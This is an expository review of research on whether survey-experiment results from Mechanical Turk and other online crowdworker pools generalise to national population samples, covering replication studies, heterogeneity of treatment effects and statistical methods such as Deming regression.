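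A bigger problem is that researchers picked these effects because they were famous, and effects tend to become famous by appearing repeatedly in different groups. By 2010 other researchers had reproduced the disease problem in many settings. Such an effect is among the least likely to depend on who takes part, so its success on MTurk is a poor guide to whether a new effect would replicate. There were also very few tests. Even if three in ten survey experiments gave a different answer on MTurk than in the population, three experiments picked at random would all give the same answer in both about a third of the time.

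Most of the comparison groups were no more representative of the public than the workers were. Keith, Tay and Harms (2017), in *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, reviewed 75 papers that evaluated MTurk. Among the studies they used to compare sample composition, they counted nine student samples and only four nationally representative ones. Even if workers and students respond alike, both may respond differently from the general public.

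Horton and colleagues found an effect that might change with the sample. They had 169 workers read either a Bible passage about charity or a text about fish, then play a prisoner's dilemma. The Bible passage raised cooperation among people who reported an experience that had convinced them God exists. Among the others it seemed to lower cooperation, though that drop could be due to chance. With about 40 people in each of four groups, the evidence is weak, and earlier studies of religious cues had given mixed results. If the pattern is real, the average effect depends on the share of believers in the sample. Of Berinsky and colleagues' workers, 42 percent reported no religion, compared with 27 percent of the national sample. An experiment like this could therefore give a different result in the population even if every worker read carefully and answered honestly.

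Another drawback of using famous experiments on MTurk is that workers take many surveys and may recognise them. Berinsky and colleagues thought habitual participants a minor concern, because 70 percent of the 1,574 people in seven of their own studies had taken part in only one, but that count left out other researchers' studies. PBS's *Inside Amazon’s hidden science factory* reports a survey by Rand in which the typical worker completed more studies in a week than the typical undergraduate does in a lifetime. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Online panels in social science research*, later found that members of other online panels had seen fewer classic experiments than MTurk workers had. The panels also produced larger effects than MTurk once the researchers screened out inattentive people. Familiarity is a plausible reason, though the panels differed from MTurk in other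 ways too. If familiarity is the reason, a classic effect might look weak on MTurk only because workers recognise the question, which would not be a problem for a new experiment.

To find out how often effects transfer from crowdworkers to the general population, researchers needed many more experiments, chosen for some reason other than fame and run on crowdworkers and a population sample at about the same time.

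## The same experiments run on Mechanical Turk and on national samples

Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, ran three experiments on a national sample and on crowdworkers at the same time. They then repeated another 20 national experiments on MTurk, whether or not the originals had found an effect.

### Three arguments and five samples

The three simultaneous experiments, from late 2012, tested framing, the idea that stressing one aspect of an issue changes people's opinion of it. In one, participants were told either how much Americans owe in student debt or that repaying a loan is a personal responsibility, then said whether the government should forgive the debt. In another, participants said whether a city should let a white supremacist group hold a rally, and only some were given a version of the question that emphasized free speech.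 In the last, participants gave their opinion of the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children, and only some were given an argument that immigrants burden society.

The national sample came from TESS. The other participants were MTurk workers, university staff, students, and voters leaving polling places in Evanston, Illinois, and Ann Arbor, Michigan. The table gives each effect as a fraction of the answer scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A positive number means the argument moved opinion in the intended direction.

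| Sample | Student debt | Rally | DREAM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| National (TESS) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| MTurk | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| University staff | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Students | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Exit poll | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

An argument against student debt forgiveness lowered support by similar amounts in the two samples, but MTurk workers were more supportive overall. Average support without the argument was 0.69 on MTurk and 0.50 in the national sample. With the argument, it was 0.49 and 0.34. (The article's appendix seems to swap the labels of the two conditions, since the article's text treats the argument as lowering support.) Workers who had read the argument therefore supported forgiveness about as much as members of the public who had not.

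The DREAM Act effect was half as large on MTurk as in the national sample. But the national estimate is based on only 133 people across the two conditions compared, so its margin of error is about ±0.10, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

The voters are the real exception. Mullinix and colleagues suggest that the free speech argument failed with them because they were already very tolerant of the rally, perhaps from having just exercised a right of their own. High tolerance can't fully explain the result, because the voters averaged 0.63 without the argument and students who read it averaged 0.69, so there was some room to rise. Nor can it explain the DREAM Act result, because that argument was meant to lower support. It lowered students' average support from 0.87 to 0.69, while the voters' stayed near 0.83. Unlike the other samples, the voters took part on paper, moments after voting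 in a presidential election, so their results may be weak evidence about what kind of people they were.

### Twenty experiments from the TESS archive

For their larger study, Mullinix and colleagues started with the whole TESS archive and removed experiments that they couldn't repeat on MTurk or that would make a poor comparison. These were experiments that had more than 4,000 respondents, needed professional programming, targeted one group such as Democrats or parents, or had effects that might depend on the date. The remaining twenty covered subjects including medical errors, school report cards, smallpox vaccination and married women's surnames. More than 9,500 workers took part and were paid about 40 cents per experiment. The experiments used the same wording as the originals and nearly the same layout.

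Each of the 20 experiments had a main comparison between two conditions, and 16 also compared another treatment group with the control group. The MTurk and national results matched in 29 of these 36 comparisons, meaning that either both samples showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction or neither showed a significant effect. In the other seven, only one sample showed a significant effect, so the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

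Only one of the seven mismatches involved effects that differed significantly from each other, so the mismatches do not show that one effect in five fails to transfer. In the experiment on environmental attitudes, for example, the effect was 0.14 scale points in the national sample and 0.28 on MTurk. This counts as a mismatch because only the MTurk effect was significant. But the difference between the two effects is 0.14 with a standard error of 0.16, which is no evidence that the samples responded differently.

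In direct tests, the two samples' effects differed significantly in four of the 20 main comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. MTurk workers responded about twice as strongly as the national sample in an experiment on home foreclosures (1.10 points against 0.57) and nearly twice as strongly in one on international law (1.17 against 0.67). They responded less strongly in an experiment on political equality (0.40 against 0.69). In an experiment on party labels, the effect was 0.41 on MTurk and −0.22 in the national sample, although the national estimate was not significantly different from zero. A few effects probably did differ in size, but they were not consistently larger or smaller on MTurk.

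Going by the published averages for all 20 experiments, the workers' mean answer in the control condition typically differed from the national one by 0.26 points, in whatever units the question used. Their effect typically differed from the national effect by 0.19 points. By the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.11 between the effects and a rather smaller one between the mean answers. The effects therefore matched more closely than the mean answers did, though the advantage was smaller than the student debt example suggests. It was clearest when politics shaped the answers. In an experiment on measuring ideology, the control means were 4.15 nationally and 3.24 on MTurk, but the effects were 0.21 and 0.09, a difference chance could easily produce.

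### Weighting the workers

Mullinix and colleagues also weighted the MTurk samples to match the census on sex, age, race, education and region. Weighting removed two of the seven mismatches in significance but widened the gap between the samples in two other experiments. Across the 20 main comparisons, it increased the average gap between the MTurk and national effects by about a quarter.

The experiment "With God on Our Side" suggests one reason. The control group averaged 3.57 in the national sample and 2.64 on MTurk, and the treatment effect was 0.67 in the national sample and 0.16 on MTurk. Weighting the MTurk sample raised its control average to 3.06, nearly halfway to the national figure, but reduced its effect to 0.06. The weights did not include religion, and MTurk workers are much less religious than the public. If religious people respond more strongly to this treatment, the weights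 corrected for the wrong traits. This evidence is weak, because even the unweighted gap between the effects could be due to chance.

### Why matching significance is a poor measure

Suppose that an effect is real and exactly the same size in two populations, and that a study of either one has a probability *p* of finding it significant. The two studies agree if both find it or both miss it, which happens with probability

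p² + (1 − p)².

If two studies each have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, a common target when researchers plan a study, they agree 68 percent of the time. If each has a 1 percent chance, they agree 98 percent of the time, because both nearly always miss the effect. Two studies far too small to detect an effect would therefore appear to replicate each other almost every time. If there is no effect at all, the two agree about 90 percent of the time. The 81 percent agreement that Mullinix and colleagues found is about what we would expect if every effect had been identical in both samples, but it could also arise if some effects differed.

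Coppock makes this objection in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, using the example of studies that have a 1 percent chance of finding an effect. Some replication projects instead count how often one study's estimate falls inside the other's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with its data. That measure has the same flaw, because small studies have intervals wide enough to include almost any estimate. Coppock prefers to correlate the two sets of estimates, which shows, without a cutoff for significance, whether the treatments with larger effects in one sample also had larger effects in the other.

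### Forty pairs of estimates

In 2015 Coppock repeated 12 published experiments on MTurk, none of them among Mullinix and colleagues' 20. Five came from well-known political science articles with available data, and most of the rest came from TESS. The experiments dealt with gun control, immigration, the death penalty, free trade and similar issues. Most tested whether an argument, a piece of information or a cue about which party supported a policy would change people's political opinions. Some of the originals used old or local samples, such as Kansans in 1999 and white residents of Minneapolis and St Paul in 1998. The MTurk samples were mostly larger than the originals.

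Several experiments had more than one treatment or outcome, so the 12 studies yielded 40 pairs of effects. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original samples, 18 were significant again on MTurk and the other seven were weaker, but all 25 kept their direction. Of the 15 that were not originally significant, 11 were not significant on MTurk either. By the crude measure of whether both effects in a pair were significant or both were not, the results matched in 29 of the 40 pairs, or 72.5 percent.

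The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.85. Coppock reports a correlation of 0.75 for Mullinix and colleagues' experiments, a figure he got from them privately. Random error in the estimates lowers such correlations, so the true effects are probably more closely correlated than this.

A correlation can also overstate how well the results match. If every effect on MTurk were half its original size, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The correlation also depends on how researchers code the direction of each treatment. Some of Coppock's treatments raised support for a policy and others lowered it, so the correlation would be fairly high even if the effects matched only in direction. Recoding all 40 pairs so that every original effect is positive lowers the correlation to about 0.66. This better measures whether the larger effects in the original samples were also larger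 on MTurk, and it still shows a substantial match.

The estimates differed most in an experiment on race and the death penalty. The effect was 0.42 SDs in the original sample of 2000 and 2001, but 0.10 on MTurk. Both estimates were significant and had the same sign, so the experiment counts as a successful replication, even though the original effect was four times as large. By the standard errors in Coppock's appendix, only two or three of the 40 pairs of estimates differ significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and this pair differs most clearly. Public opinion may have changed in the fourteen years between the two versions.

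Three of the 12 studies allow a cleaner test, because Coppock also repeated them on new national samples from TESS. The ten effects from these samples correlated at 0.96 with the MTurk effects and 0.85 with the originals. The 2015 national results therefore resembled the 2015 MTurk results slightly more than they resembled the earlier national results. For example, news coverage of political polarisation raised people's estimates of how polarised the country was by 0.16 SDs in the original, 0.36 on MTurk and 0.47 in the new national sample. Without the new national sample, a reader might have attributed the larger MTurk effect to the use of crowdworkers.

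One of the seven effects that lost significance on MTurk came from these three studies. In an experiment on free trade, an argument for trade had oddly reduced support for it by 0.17 SDs. The reduction was 0.08 SDs on MTurk and 0.03 in the new national sample, so the effect did not replicate in either sample.

*The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2021) reports that, across all 40 pairs, the median MTurk effect was 66 percent of the original. Journals are more likely to publish large effects, and a large estimate is often partly luck, so even an exact repetition on the same population would usually give a smaller one. The smaller MTurk effects therefore need not mean that workers respond less than other people. In the three studies with new national samples, the ten effects averaged 0.18 SDs in all three versions (original,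 MTurk and new national).

### Smaller effects in 2020

Between March and July 2020, Peyton and colleagues ran 33 replications of 12 earlier studies on Lucid, an online marketplace where suppliers sell access to survey respondents. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a week, with quotas to match the census. They mainly wanted to know whether experiments still worked during a pandemic. Many of the earlier results came from students or other online volunteers, so only part of this evidence compares crowdworkers with a population sample.

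By Peyton and colleagues' criteria, 10 of the 12 studies replicated, one partially replicated and one did not replicate. In the study that did not replicate, Americans learned that less than one cent of every federal dollar went to foreign aid. This information raised support for aid in a 1998 national telephone survey but made no significant difference on Lucid.

The other effects were mostly in the expected direction but smaller. Of the 69 replication estimates that could be compared with earlier ones, 65 had the expected sign, and they averaged 73 percent of their earlier size. This percentage was very different in one study than in the rest.

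The study that held up best asked people to choose between two imaginary immigrants whose education, occupation, country of origin and other attributes varied at random. The original sample came from KnowledgePanel, so this study does compare a population sample with paid volunteers. It measured 41 effects, such as how much a college degree raised an immigrant's chance of being chosen, and the effects in the Lucid sample averaged 87 percent of the original size. In the other 11 studies, the effects with the expected sign averaged only about half their earlier size. In a 2022 correction, Peyton and colleagues reported that 14 of these studies' 28 estimates differed significantly from the earlier results.

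One of the 11 studies concerned moral judgment. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says he does not care about its effect on the environment. The programme then either harms or helps the environment. People are much more likely to say that the chairman caused the side effect intentionally when it is harmful. The gap was 59 percentage points among visitors to a New York park in Knobe's original study and 64 in a large online replication in 2018, but 39 on Lucid, according to Peyton and colleagues. A version about a COVID-19 drug that harmed or helped older patients gave 38. The Lucid results therefore matched the direction of the effect but showed a much smaller one than the earlier studies.

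Peyton and colleagues attribute the smaller effects mainly to inattention. If 73 percent of people paid attention and the rest showed no effect, every effect would shrink to 73 percent of its full size. Other researchers had found that a similar share of Lucid respondents, about 70 percent, passed attention checks in those months. In the replication of an experiment on trust in government, the effect was 0.39 SDs among people who had passed a check beforehand and 0.08 among those who had failed. Only 19 percent passed, compared with 87 percent of the MTurk workers who took the same check in 2017. Many respondents seem to have come from mobile games. In a later Lucid survey, half said they had come from a game, and 38 percent of this group passed an easy check, compared with 82 percent of the others.

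Inattention probably explains only part of the shrinkage. As Peyton and colleagues point out, earlier samples weren't fully attentive either, so their effects should be adjusted upwards too. People who fail attention checks may also differ from those who pass in other ways that affect their answers. And inattention should have weakened the effects in the experiment on choosing between immigrants as much as in the others, unless attention was better that week or the task held people's interest.

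An experiment on nuclear weapons produced very different effects on MTurk and Lucid, two pools of paid volunteers. People read that the United States could destroy a terrorist weapons laboratory with a nuclear or a conventional strike, either of which would kill 1,000 civilians. Lowering the conventional strike's chance of success from 90 to 45 percent raised the share who preferred the nuclear strike by 48 points in the original YouGov sample, 51 points in an earlier replication on MTurk, and 13 points on Lucid. MTurk participants saw the odds again before choosing, and those who answered questions about the article correctly entered a draw for a $100 bonus, which Lucid did not allow. The difference between the two pools may have more to do with how carefully people read than with their age or politics.

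### Prolific and people who never answer

None of these large comparisons used Prolific, but a newer study did. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025) ran six well-known political science experiments on 13,163 people from three kinds of sample, to test whether researchers should ask the same question before and after a treatment. It found that this method works in both probability and non-probability samples, but this does not establish that the effects are the same size in both. The case for trusting effects from Prolific therefore still rests largely on its similarity to MTurk, and the Lucid results show that one paid online pool can perform much worse than another.

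National panels also miss part of the public, because most people they invite never join. Hartman and Jessee point out in *Generalizing Experimental Results* that matching results from a convenience sample and a panel don't show how people who refuse both would respond. They are using more than 50 TESS experiments on NORC's panel to study whether effects differ for these people. If so, MTurk and a national panel could give the same wrong estimate for the public.

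### Which experiments researchers chose to repeat

These comparisons avoid the main weakness of the early MTurk replications, which tested only famous effects, but they are not a random selection of survey experiments. TESS, which peer-reviews proposals, accepted 11 percent of them in 2013 and 14 percent in 2014. Coppock chose studies with fairly precise estimates and available data, and suspects that this partly explains why they replicated so well. By comparison, when a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, only a third to a half of the results held up, depending on the measure. Peyton and colleagues excluded some designs with small effects because their own samples were too small to detect those effects.

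Using high-quality original studies makes the test of crowdworkers fair in one respect, since an effect that was never real cannot show whether samples differ. A more serious problem is that the selection may have favoured effects that are similar for everyone. Mullinix and colleagues had good practical reasons for leaving out every experiment aimed at a particular group, but researchers often design such experiments because they expect that group to respond differently. Coppock attributes the close match in the other studies to treatments that affect most people alike. For *Cross-Sample Comparisons and External Validity* (corrected in 2019), Krupnikov and Levine chose treatments that should affect some groups more than others, and Coppock calculates a correlation of only 0.41 from their data.

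The experiments were also narrow in scope. Most tried to shift opinions about public policy, and nearly all the participants were American adults. An argument for free trade gives people a reason to change their minds, whereas a moral dilemma experiment changes the act they are judging, for example by making a death intended. Finding that liberals and conservatives respond alike to a trade argument is therefore weak evidence about whether religious and secular people respond alike to a change in intention.

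Four of the experiments in Mullinix and colleagues' and Coppock's studies are closer to moral judgment than the rest, and their results are less consistent than the overall figures. The medical errors experiment found almost identical effects in the two samples, 0.42 points nationally and 0.40 on MTurk. An experiment on how to detain and interrogate terrorism suspects found practically no effect in either sample, so it offers little information about whether a real effect would transfer. The main effect in the foreclosure experiment was twice as large on MTurk as in the national sample, and the death penalty effect was a quarter of its original size. Four experiments are too few to show that moral contrasts transfer worse than political ones, but they give no reason to assume that a moral contrast will be the same size in both samples.

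## Tests of whether different kinds of people respond alike

Average effects may have matched across samples because different kinds of people responded alike, or because their differences were unrelated to who does paid surveys. If everyone responds alike, a new pool of respondents such as Prolific should work as well as MTurk did. If people respond differently and the differences happened to balance out on MTurk, they might not in another pool, and the average would be a poor guide to how any one group responds.

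### Sixteen kinds of people in 27 experiments

Coppock and colleagues compared subgroups of participants in 27 of the experiments that researchers had already run on both kinds of sample, with 101,745 responses in all. They sorted participants by six traits that nearly every study had recorded: age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. Splitting each trait into two or three categories gave 16 subgroups, such as women, conservatives and people over 60. For each experiment, they compared the effect in each subgroup of the original sample with the effect in the same subgroup on MTurk. Some studies had not measured every trait, which left 393 comparisons.

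The effects in the two samples differed significantly in 59 comparisons, or 15 percent, while chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. But the comparisons overlap, because the same person can count as a woman, a Democrat and a college graduate. If an experiment's average effect changed between the two samples, perhaps because they were taken years apart, many of its 16 comparisons would change too. A few such experiments could account for most of the excess.

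None of the 393 comparisons had significant effects with opposite signs in the two samples. Coppock (2016) similarly found that no subgroup in 20 persuasion experiments moved away from the information it received, whether subgroups were defined by demographics, prior attitudes or both. These results are reassuring about the direction of average effects, but less so about small reversals within subgroups, which would rarely be significant in both samples.

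### Fitting a line when both estimates are noisy

Counts of significant results depend heavily on sample size, so Coppock and colleagues relied mainly on regression slopes. For each subgroup, they plotted one point per experiment, with the MTurk effect on the horizontal axis and the original effect on the vertical. If the effects were identical in both samples, the points would fall along a line with a slope of 1.

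Ordinary regression would make this slope too flat because it measures only vertical distance from the line, treating the MTurk estimates on the horizontal axis as exact. Those estimates contain random error, which spreads the points sideways. If random error made up half of the variance in the MTurk estimates, ordinary regression would give a slope of only 0.5 even if the true effects were identical in both samples. Deming regression corrects for this by measuring both horizontal and vertical distance from the line and accounting for each estimate's precision.

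The corrected slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01. These are some of the 16:

| Subgroup | Slope | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.71 | 0.37 to 1.05 |
| Moderates | 1.01 | 0.49 to 1.53 |
| Conservatives | 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| Graduate school | 0.72 | 0.28 to 1.15 |
| Over 60 | 0.95 | 0.61 to 1.29 |
| Nonwhite | 0.95 | 0.45 to 1.46 |

Conservatives are the only subgroup whose interval excludes 1, and it only barely does. Coppock and colleagues connect this with a common belief that conservatives on MTurk are unusual. The evidence for that is thin, because the liberals' slope is even lower, though its wider interval includes 1. With 16 intervals, about one would also be expected to miss the true slope by chance. A slope below 1 on this graph means that effects tended to be larger on MTurk, so conservative workers were, if anything, more responsive than conservatives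 in the original samples.

### Comparing subgroups within one experiment

Slopes near 1 show that a treatment with a strong effect on women in one sample also had a strong effect on women in the other. This could happen whether or not men and women responded alike, so the slopes do not explain why the averages matched. Coppock and colleagues therefore drew a second set of graphs, one for each experiment, with a point for each subgroup.

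If a treatment moves women by 0.4 SDs and men by nothing, with an average effect of about 0.2 in both samples, the women's point on the graph for that experiment would be near 0.4 on both axes and the men's near zero. A line through the two points would have a slope of about 1. If the treatment instead moves everyone by 0.2 SDs, only random error would separate the subgroups' points. A line through them could then have any slope, including a very large one if the line is nearly vertical.

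The real graphs looked like the shapeless cloud. Seventeen of the 27 slopes were positive and ten were negative. They ranged from −58 to 4.7, and one had a confidence interval from −397 to 351. Most subgroup effects were close to the average effect in their experiment. Treatments differed a good deal in strength, but people given the same treatment apparently responded to it similarly, at least when grouped by these six traits, which favours the first explanation.

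A joint test of whether the pattern of subgroup effects differed between samples found a difference in only two of the 27 experiments, close to what chance would produce. Coppock and colleagues regard this as further support for low heterogeneity, though they warn that the test had little power in some experiments. Even where the test had enough power, the support is weak, because the test would not detect subgroup differences that were the same in both samples, such as women responding more than men in both.

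### A test that needs no list of traits

A treatment might also affect people differently for reasons the questionnaires did not record. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* therefore includes a test, developed by Peng Ding, Avi Feller and Luke Miratrix, that uses only the answers to the outcome question.

If a treatment moves everyone by the same amount, it shifts the whole distribution of answers without changing its shape. The test subtracts each condition's average from its answers to remove the shift. It then compares the share of people at or below each value in each condition, and records the largest gap between the two shares. A large gap suggests that the shapes differ.

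To find out how large a gap chance could produce, the researcher assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, say 0.2. People in the control condition would have answered 0.2 higher with the treatment, and people in the treatment condition would have answered 0.2 lower without it. With both answers filled in for each person, a computer can reassign people to conditions at random thousands of times and calculate the gap each time. The *p*-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the one in the actual data. Because the true effect is unknown, the researcher repeats the procedure for every plausible value and keeps the largest *p*-value.

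Coppock ran this test on the 12 experiments he had repeated on MTurk, including the three he had also repeated on new national samples. The last column shows the results after correction for the number of tests.

| Sample | Comparisons | Significant | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| MTurk | 40 | 9 | 8 |
| New national | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Coppock's text contrasts 1 significant comparison out of 40 in the original samples with 8 out of 40 on MTurk, but the first figure is uncorrected and the second is corrected. With either corrected or uncorrected figures, the original samples show almost no sign that effects vary, while about a fifth of the MTurk comparisons do, well above the two expected by chance. Only one comparison, from the free trade experiment, was significant in more than one sample.

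The test may have found variation in the MTurk samples that it missed in the originals because the MTurk samples were mostly larger. Ceiling effects may also have changed the distribution of the MTurk answers, if workers started nearer the end of the scale on some questions. Coppock concludes from the many non-significant results that constant effects could plausibly explain the match between samples. The eight MTurk results that did show variation are a reason to call the effects "similar" rather than "constant".

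In Coppock's simulations with 500 people per condition, the test had about an 80 percent chance of detecting variation in effects when their SD across people was 0.2, and about a 60 percent chance when it was 0.1. The treatments moved opinion by roughly 0.2 SDs on average, so the test could easily miss variation half as large as the average effect.

Those figures also depend on the simulations' favourable assumption that people with higher starting answers always respond more. Under that assumption, an effect SD of 0.2 widens the spread of answers by 20 percent. If responses were unrelated to starting answers, the same variation would widen the spread by only 2 percent (√(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02), which is far harder to detect. Some variation cannot be detected at any sample size. If a treatment moved half of a sample from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale and the other half from 5 to 3, the distribution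 would not change.

### People who had to be asked twice

Hartman and Jessee worried that MTurk and national panels both miss people who would respond differently. They have since tested this with Moniz and Ramirez-Perez in *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* (2024), using 50 TESS experiments. The paper's appendix describes the experiments.

NORC recruits its panel in two stages. It first sends mailings with a few dollars in cash, telephones some households and offers $20 for joining. About 6 percent of households accept. It then draws a random sample of the households that did not respond, sends them a FedEx package with $10 and an offer of $50, and has interviewers visit most of them. About 28 percent of this group join. Moniz and colleagues called people from the first stage "eager" and people from the second "reluctant". The reluctant members were younger than the eager ones (44 on average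 versus 49), less likely to have a degree (33 percent versus 40) and less likely to be white (60 percent versus 68).

The researchers picked one main effect from each experiment and estimated it separately for the two groups. One experiment tested whether people feel less hostile towards the other party's candidate when that candidate shares their policy positions. The gap between their feelings towards the two candidates shrank by 0.79 standard deviations among eager members and 0.63 among reluctant ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all 50 experiments, Deming regression gave a slope of 1.03 with a standard error of 0.06, well within one standard error of the slope of 1 that equal effects would give. Slopes within subgroups ranged from 0.84 for people under 40 to 1.54 for independents, but the estimate for independents was very imprecise.

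Moniz and colleagues also used causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches many combinations of traits for groups with larger or smaller effects. They found significant variation in 12 of the 50 experiments, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The predicted effects differed between eager and reluctant members in four experiments, barely more than expected by chance. The variation between people therefore had little to do with willingness to take surveys, so the second explanation, differences unrelated to joining, may be right for those 12 experiments.

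Crowdworkers are presumably among the people most eager to take part in studies, so the result is encouraging for experiments on them. It does not show how the most reluctant people would respond, since most of those NORC approached a second time still refused.

According to the appendix, heterogeneity can also depend on how researchers define a treatment. An endorsement from a Republican leader should persuade Republicans more than Democrats. But in the experiments on party endorsements, researchers coded people as treated if the endorsement came from their own party. Under that definition, the effect is the same for both parties if Republicans and Democrats follow their own leaders equally.

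### The case for expecting variation

Many behavioural scientists instead presume that different kinds of people respond differently. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* that researchers should expect effects to vary with people and circumstances, and should be suspicious of the idea of a single "true effect".

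One example is Opower, a company that tells households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. In 17 field experiments with about 600,000 households, these comparisons reduced energy use by an average of 2 percent. When the programme expanded to another 8 million households, the average effect was much smaller. The first communities had been unusually wealthy and environmentally minded, and a family that heats a swimming pool can save energy more easily than one that would have to replace its refrigerator. The first estimate was precise and came from a huge sample, but that sample did not represent the households that joined later.

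Bryan and colleagues limit their argument to interventions meant to change behaviour, which explains part of the disagreement. A household's ability to cut its energy bill depends on its house and income, whereas anyone can change a rating after reading an argument. But they also cite evidence closer to survey experiments, an analysis of replications in nationally representative samples. It found that many classic effects, including conformity and biases in judgment, were substantially stronger among younger, more educated and wealthier people than in the whole population. Crowdworkers are younger and more educated than the public, so crowdworker samples might overstate such effects.

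The six traits in Coppock and colleagues' analysis may also be the wrong ones. *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Johnson and Sugerman) tested text-based interventions on more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one in-person panel. Effects differed widely between panels, and the differences were associated with attentiveness, experience and two kinds of intelligence, traits that studies seldom measure. Coppock and colleagues also omit religion, and their single "nonwhite" category would hide any difference between Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents.

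*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), gives a different impression from a broader comparison of 70 projects, in each of which many laboratories repeated the same study. Results varied relatively little between populations, and much more with study design and how researchers analysed the data. If moral judgment follows this pattern, the effect of intention may depend more on whether the story involves a mine or a hospital than on who reads it. But Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, reply that any such finding depends on which populations the researchers compare. Laboratories that all recruited similar students would get similar results even if students and pensioners responded very differently.

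### How large an undetected difference could be

Coppock and colleagues accept that their categories were rough and their subgroups small. They expect larger samples would reveal differences, but argue that differences only such samples can detect cannot be large. They also think that if familiar traits hardly matter, unmeasured traits probably don't matter much either.

If *n* people are split equally between two conditions and answers are measured in SDs, the standard error of the average effect is 2/√*n*. The standard error of the difference between the effects in two equal subgroups is twice as large, 4/√*n*. An experiment therefore needs about 800 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 SDs, but about 12,500 for the same chance of detecting that liberals respond 0.1 SDs more than conservatives. None of the 27 experiments came near that size, so any of them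 could have missed a subgroup difference half as large as a typical effect.

If an effect differs by 0.1 SDs between liberals and conservatives, having too many liberals in a sample would bias the average only slightly. If their share among crowdworkers is 30 percentage points too high, the error is 0.30 × 0.1, or 0.03 SDs, on an effect of 0.2 SDs. The argument that different groups respond alike is therefore a good reason to trust average effects from crowdworkers, but a poor one for concluding that liberals and conservatives respond equally. It is weaker if crowdworkers differ from the public on several relevant traits at once, because errors of 0.03 SDs from youth, education and politics could add up.

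The second argument holds for unmeasured traits that go along with measured ones, as religiosity tends to go along with age and ideology, but not for attentiveness, which can differ between two people of the same age and ideology.

Recent work has mostly made researchers more sceptical of particular claims about who responds more. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) traces the search for such differences to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in 1957 urged colleagues to find treatments suited to different kinds of people but by 1975 complained that successive studies found different patterns. In four large replication projects, only about one in five claims that an effect depended on another factor held up, compared with half of claims about average effects. In psychology, the factors researchers study typically change an effect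 by 0.05 SDs or less. Newer data look similar. In five replicated experiments that *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used as a human benchmark, 2 of 30 differences between subgroups were significant, against 1.5 expected by chance. The margins of error on those two were about 0.25 SDs, so the experiments could have missed all but large differences.

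But von Hippel and Schuetze think that many treatments do affect different people differently, and that most of this variation remains unexplained even after researchers have tested every trait they measured. Unexplained variation is harmless in a crowdworker experiment if it is unrelated to whether people do paid surveys, and Moniz and colleagues' results suggest that the two are often unrelated.

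## Experiments where crowdworkers and population samples gave different results

Average effects found in crowdworker samples usually replicated in population samples, but some did not. Results can differ because a treatment works only on people who are scarce among crowdworkers, or because many workers already give the highest possible answer. Workers may also read carelessly or recognise the question. Sometimes years passed between the two studies, and some differences are due to chance. A researcher who knows which of these problems to expect can often prevent them or at least estimate their size.

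### Treatments meant to affect only some people

Krupnikov and Levine ran the same four experiments on students, MTurk workers and a national sample from YouGov, a polling company that selects people from a volunteer panel so that the sample resembles the population. In the simplest experiment, people reported how many hours a day they followed political news. Some chose from answers between "up to 30 minutes" and "more than 2.5 hours", and others from a range that started at "up to 2.5 hours". People tend to treat the range of answers as a hint about what is normal, so more people should report following the news heavily when given the higher range.

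The other three experiments each involved a moderator, a trait that changes the size of an effect. One used a news article to shift opinion on whether foreign investors should own larger shares of US airlines. Krupnikov and Levine expected the article to affect Democrats but not independents or Republicans. The last two experiments, on the death penalty and the Electoral College, tested whether experience of taking part in research matters. In the Electoral College experiment, participants were told that, based on their earlier answers, they would be most persuaded by either political scientists or a majority of citizens, depending on the version. They then read that this group wanted to abolish the Electoral College. Practised survey takers might recognise such a manipulation, so the theory predicted effects only among people who had taken part in few studies.

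The table shows some of the effects, with standard errors in brackets. The experiments used different answer scales, so effects can be compared only within the same experiment.

| Experiment and group | Students | MTurk | YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| News hours, everyone | 0.66 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.22 (0.05) |
| Airlines, everyone | 0.63 (0.33) | 1.08 (0.23) | 0.23 (0.30) |
| Airlines, Democrats | 1.33 (0.51) | 1.22 (0.30) | 0.98 (0.50) |
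| Airlines, independents | −0.92 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.38) | −0.27 (0.58) |
| Airlines, Republicans | 0.64 (0.61) | 1.57 (0.84) | 0.27 (0.59) |
| Death penalty, low experience | −0.55 (0.63) | 0.11 (0.54) | −1.59 (0.69) |
| Electoral College, low experience | 0.04 (0.33) | −0.37 (0.34) | −0.83 (0.35) |

The 2014 article reported that many of these effects differed significantly between samples. Coppock later reanalysed the data and found an error in the program that had compared the samples. In 2019, Krupnikov and Levine published a corrigendum with all 27 comparisons recalculated. The number of differences significant at the 5 percent level fell from 14 to five. Among the nine comparisons between MTurk and YouGov, it fell from six to one.

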